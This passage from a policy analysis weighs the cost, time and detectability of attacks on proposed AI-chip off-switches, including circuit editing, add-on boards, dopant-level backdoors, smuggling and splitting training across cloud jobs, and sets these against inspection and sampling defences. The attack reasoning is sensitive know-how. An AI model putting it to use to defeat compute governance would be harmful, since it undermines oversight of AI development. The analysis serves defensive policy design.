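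Ruined chips could use up the budget, though. If half survive, the project has to buy 20,000 chips for $600 million. If 30% survive, it needs about 33,000, which takes the whole $1 billion and leaves nothing for microscopes. If defeating an off-switch required 1,000 edits per chip, operators could make no more than about one mistake per 1,400 edits if at least half the chips were to survive.

Time is another constraint. If an ion-beam machine can unlock one chip a day, 20 machines would need 500 days to unlock 10,000 chips. A hundred machines would finish in 100 days and cost $200 million, assuming $2 million each. Skilled operators might be harder to find than machines, and a secret project that hired dozens of them would risk attracting attention. Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to watch for specialists who suddenly change their behaviour, although they were writing about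 AI researchers.

One chip a day is also optimistic if the attacker must edit thousands of security blocks on each chip. At ten minutes per edit, 1,000 edits take almost seven days. At that rate, twenty machines would need nine and a half years to edit 10,000 chips, even if they never ruined one.

Any delay reduces what the attacker gains, because accelerators become obsolete. O'Gara and colleagues assume that they have a working life of around three years and that a new generation comes out every two years. The table shows how much of the 10,000 chips' combined working life would be left for an attacker who has 20 machines or workbenches and uses each chip as soon as it is unlocked, counting three years from when the attacker first gets the chips.

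| Attack | Time to unlock 10,000 chips | Working life left | Working life left if development takes a year first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add-on board, 25 chips a day per workbench | 20 days | 99% | 66% |
| Circuit editing, one day per chip | 500 days | 77% | 44% |
| Circuit editing, one day per attempt, half the chips ruined | 1,000 days | 54% | 24% |
| Circuit editing, seven days per chip | 9.5 years | 16% | 7% |

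If the manufacturer fixes the known weaknesses in every generation, the attacker has to start again each time. O'Gara and colleagues call this a kind of built-in planned obsolescence. But an attacker who can't buy replacements might put up with the electricity bill and keep old chips running for six years instead of the assumed three. The 500-day attack with a year of development would then leave 72% of the chips' working life instead of 44%.

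### Does the attacker mind getting caught?

Attackers differ in how much they will spend and in how much they mind being caught. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers distinguish three settings. In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and are very anxious not to be discovered. In a covertly adversarial one, they will spend substantial sums but still want to avoid being caught. In an openly adversarial one, they will spend even more and don't care whether they are caught.

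Ansari sorts attackers by capability instead. Commercial companies would mostly look for weak firmware or mistakes in the licence-checking logic. Well-funded non-state groups could also use side channels and voltage glitches. States have laboratories that can edit, probe and fully reverse engineer a chip.

The two schemes don't line up neatly, because a state might attack in secret or openly. Combining them gives four plausible cases:

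| Attacker | Setting | Likely methods | Main deterrent or obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company avoiding fees or reporting | Minimally adversarial | Flaws in firmware and licence checks | Fear of discovery |
| Secret project with $1 billion | Covertly adversarial | Glitches, side channels and some circuit editing | Cost and time per chip; discovery |
| State that has signed an agreement | Covertly adversarial | Any laboratory method; compromise of the supply chain | Discovery by inspectors or foreign intelligence |
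| State cut off by export controls | Openly adversarial | The same methods, without the need for secrecy | Cost and time per chip |

An off-switch that is good enough for the first case could be useless in the last. Ansari thinks signed firmware and properly enforced secure boot, which high-end accelerators already have in some form, can in principle deal with commercial attackers. But Ansari also quotes a RAND Corporation report, according to which the H100's existing features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". A company willing to open its servers could therefore do more than this tier assumes.

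### Do state attacks scale?

Ansari argues that laboratory attacks by states "do not scale", because editing or probing thousands of chips one at a time is economically implausible even for a highly capable attacker. Ansari gives no cost estimate, and the figures for Petrie's $1 billion project suggest that the claim's truth depends on how many edits the chip's design forces an attacker to make. An attack that needs 1,000 successful edits per chip is implausible, but one that needs a single edit looks affordable for a well-funded private project, and certainly for a state.

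A state may also need its best laboratory only to develop the attack. If specialists take a few chips apart and find a shared key, or a fault that a technician can reproduce with cheap equipment, most of the cost moves from *c* to *F*. Ansari puts voltage glitches in the non-state tier and describes physical attacks there as "selective rather than industrial". But a state can use glitches too, and glitches are the easiest of these attacks to automate.

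Factories already modify AI hardware in quantity when it is profitable. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that rebuilt gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. The work involved moving components between circuit boards, which is far easier than editing a die. It would still be a reasonable model for fitting an add-on board to thousands of accelerators, or for separating an accelerator from an external chip that checks its licence. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing components so that they check each other's identities and do not work in a new combination.

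### Attacks through the supply chain

Ansari makes an exception for attacks that begin before the chip is finished, and considers them the more serious threat from states. Someone could add a backdoor during design, die manufacturing, or packaging, and it would then be present in a whole production run. In the cost formula, *c* would be little more than the price of the chip, and nearly every chip would survive.

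Which states could do this depends on what the off-switch is for. If the United States used it to enforce export controls, a foreign government would have to infiltrate companies that O'Gara and colleagues say are mostly in countries allied with the United States. Under a treaty that also bound the United States, other members would have to worry about the American government, which could influence those companies much more easily.

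Petrie recommends auditing the final design, then taking apart and imaging a random sample of finished chips. Aarne and Petrie calculate how likely this is to work. If inspectors test a share *p* of all chips and *b* chips have a backdoor, the chance that they test at least one of those is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵇ

With one chip in every 1,000 tested:

| Chips with a backdoor | Chance that inspectors test at least one |
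|---|---|
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% |

An attacker who needs 10,000 chips will therefore almost certainly have at least one tested, but the inspectors still have to recognise the backdoor. If they would notice it in only one in ten tested chips, their chance of finding it in a batch of 10,000 falls to 63%.

Some backdoors are very hard to notice. Manufacturers add impurities called dopants to silicon to control how each transistor behaves. TTI Europe (2016), a components distributor, describes how changing the dopants can permanently fix a transistor's input at 0 or 1 without adding or removing any gates or wires. Finding the change often requires stripping the whole chip and imaging it thoroughly with an electron microscope. In an off-switch, one altered transistor might be enough to make a licence check always pass. O'Gara and colleagues add that as chips grow more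 complex, it becomes harder for attackers to find the security circuits and for defenders to find hidden changes.

Sampling cannot catch a backdoor in the approved design, because every chip would match that design. Aarne and Petrie suggest an international design process in which engineers must justify each choice to suspicious colleagues. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a security processor, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. A backdoor in one processor would then be useless unless the blocs colluded. The blocs would still need to trust the enclosure around both processors, and the duplication might raise the cost of the security measures from 5% to 10% of the accelerator's price.

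Aarne and Petrie also propose giving each customer a random selection of devices. If 10,000 out of a million chips had a backdoor, a customer who bought 100,000 would get only about 1,000 of them. They think random allocation, independent testing and observers in the factories would together make production harder to attack than the finished devices. That seems plausible for a backdoor in a few batches, but nobody has yet built such a system of oversight for AI chips.

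### Seals and inspectors

Ansari argues that an off-switch doesn't have to be impossible to defeat if tampering leaves evidence. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA keeps accounts of the material, inspects sites, uses remote surveillance and satellite images, and takes environmental samples. A government that breaks a seal on a nuclear store has to expect an inspector to find out.

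CNAS calls tamper-evident chips "a promising and relatively feasible next step", which might give enough security wherever inspectors can visit occasionally. Aarne and Petrie describe a scheme in which a registry would record who owns each chip and preferably where it is. Inspectors would visit at random, check that the owner still had the chips, and look for damage. Between visits, tamper-resistant cameras could watch the racks, and each device could log when it was switched off. Owners would have to send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction, so that they couldn't report a working accelerator as broken and take it to a laboratory.

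An attacker who needs thousands of chips makes the inspectors' job easier. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators and the inspectors recognise every one that someone has tampered with:

| Accelerators tampered with | Random checks needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 299 |
| 100 | About 2,950 |
| 10 | About 25,900 |

Even if the inspectors missed half the evidence, they would need only 59 checks to catch an owner who had tampered with 10,000 accelerators. The penalty could also be much larger than the gain. If the owner stood to lose the licences for all 100,000 accelerators, worth $3 billion at $30,000 each, a 10% chance of discovery would mean an expected loss of $300 million, which is what the 10,000 tampered accelerators are worth.

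These figures depend on tampering leaving a mark visible to inspectors. An ion-beam edit is far too small to see, and cutting through the die to look for it would destroy the chip. Inspectors would have to rely on seals around the accelerator, but owners may have legitimate reasons to break them, such as removing a cooler or replacing a board. A laboratory that can edit a chip might also be able to forge a seal. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible today, but cites a proposed set of assurance levels for AI audits in which the highest level is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". That level includes short-notice inspections and destructive testing of sample chips.

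Owners can also refuse to let inspectors in. The licensor could respond by withholding licences, but this would stop only the accelerators whose switches still worked. A government that planned to break an agreement would therefore tamper with its chips in secret and then expel the inspectors. North Korea publicly expelled the IAEA's inspectors at the end of 2002 and still tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

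Even inspectors who are given honest access may arrive too late. If they visit once a year, an owner with 20 machines that each take a day per chip could start just after a visit and unlock 7,300 accelerators before the next one. Monthly visits would reduce that to about 600, but would do little against the add-on board, which could unlock all 10,000 in 20 days. Tamper evidence therefore works best for a switch that is already slow to defeat.

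Frequent inspections need many inspectors and are more intrusive. Ansari quotes Lennart Heim, Markus Anderljung and Haydn Belfield, who advocate governing AI through compute, as warning that intrusive measures "risk infringing on civil liberties". Cameras in data centres would also have to show tampering without revealing what the owner was computing.

### Easier ways to get computing power

Ansari says that defeating the switch should cost companies and non-state groups more than complying with the rules. But an attacker whom the rules exclude can't comply, so the cost of defeating the switch should instead be compared with the cost of getting computing power in other ways.

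The most obvious alternative is an accelerator without a switch, which means any accelerator now on the market. CNAS reported in January 2024 that AI chips were already being smuggled. Longterm Wiki's *Hardware-Enabled Governance* says smugglers took more than 100,000 export-controlled GPUs to China in 2024. The wiki is a secondary source and smuggling is hard to count, but even a tenth of that number would be as many as Petrie's attacker wants. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, supports location checks for advanced American chips because "we have no idea where they go".

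Suppose a smuggled accelerator without a switch costs $45,000, 50% more than the legal price. If the attacker could get locked accelerators at the legal price, the smuggled one would be cheaper than the edited accelerator at $72,000 but more expensive than the one with the add-on board at $32,100. As long as smuggled accelerators were plentiful, making the switch cost more than $45,000 per chip to defeat would add no protection against this attacker.

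That changes as older accelerators fall behind. If a new, locked accelerator does 2.5 times as much work as the smuggled older one, editing the new one costs $28,800 per unit of work, compared with $45,000 for the old one. The new accelerator would probably also use less electricity for the same work. Attackers might therefore ignore an off-switch in its first year but find it worth attacking by its third.

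O'Gara and colleagues warn that manufacturers are making more and more chips without these mechanisms, so each delay leaves more of them in circulation. Petrie cites a finding by Luke Emberson and David Owen that the total computing power of NVIDIA's chips doubles every ten months. If that growth continued and every new chip had a switch, chips without one would provide half of the total after ten months and about 8% after three years. But the number of chips without a switch would fall only as they wore out, and an attacker needs a certain number of chips, whatever their share of the world's stock. Aarne and Petrie propose a census of existing AI chips and hope that owners could return some to have protection added.

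Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming cards, even though the best ones are not dramatically less powerful for AI than data-centre accelerators and may be better value. They expect inspectors and intelligence agencies to notice if a state or large company used them on a large scale. Smaller groups could still get modest amounts of computing power this way.

An attacker could also rent accelerators that have valid licences. Ansari cites a RAND calculation about BLOOM, a language model whose training took 5.8 × 10²³ operations. In theory, its developers could have hidden the training by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10²² operations each. An off-switch would not detect this, because every accelerator would have permission to run. To detect it, cloud companies would have to identify their customers and share information about them.

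A state can also make its own chips. Ansari reports conflicting assessments of China's industry, from "generations behind" in important areas to nearly equal to recent Western designs. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that American controls on chips and hardware will not by themselves prevent China from developing advanced AI further. Ansari also cites an economic model in which overly strict export controls speed up a rival's own chip development. An off-switch might have the same effect, especially if it worked well, because a buyer who could not defeat it would have more reason to choose a Chinese accelerator.

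Smuggled chips without a switch will be easiest to find at first, so early off-switches may not need to resist the best laboratories. CNAS recommends starting with licences in firmware for exports to places with a high risk of diversion, then adding tamper evidence and working towards stronger protection in later generations of chips. Draft legislation from the U.S. House of Representatives (2025) also allows for later improvements to the "chip security mechanisms" it would require, since the government would have to assess what enhancements they needed within two years of the law taking effect.
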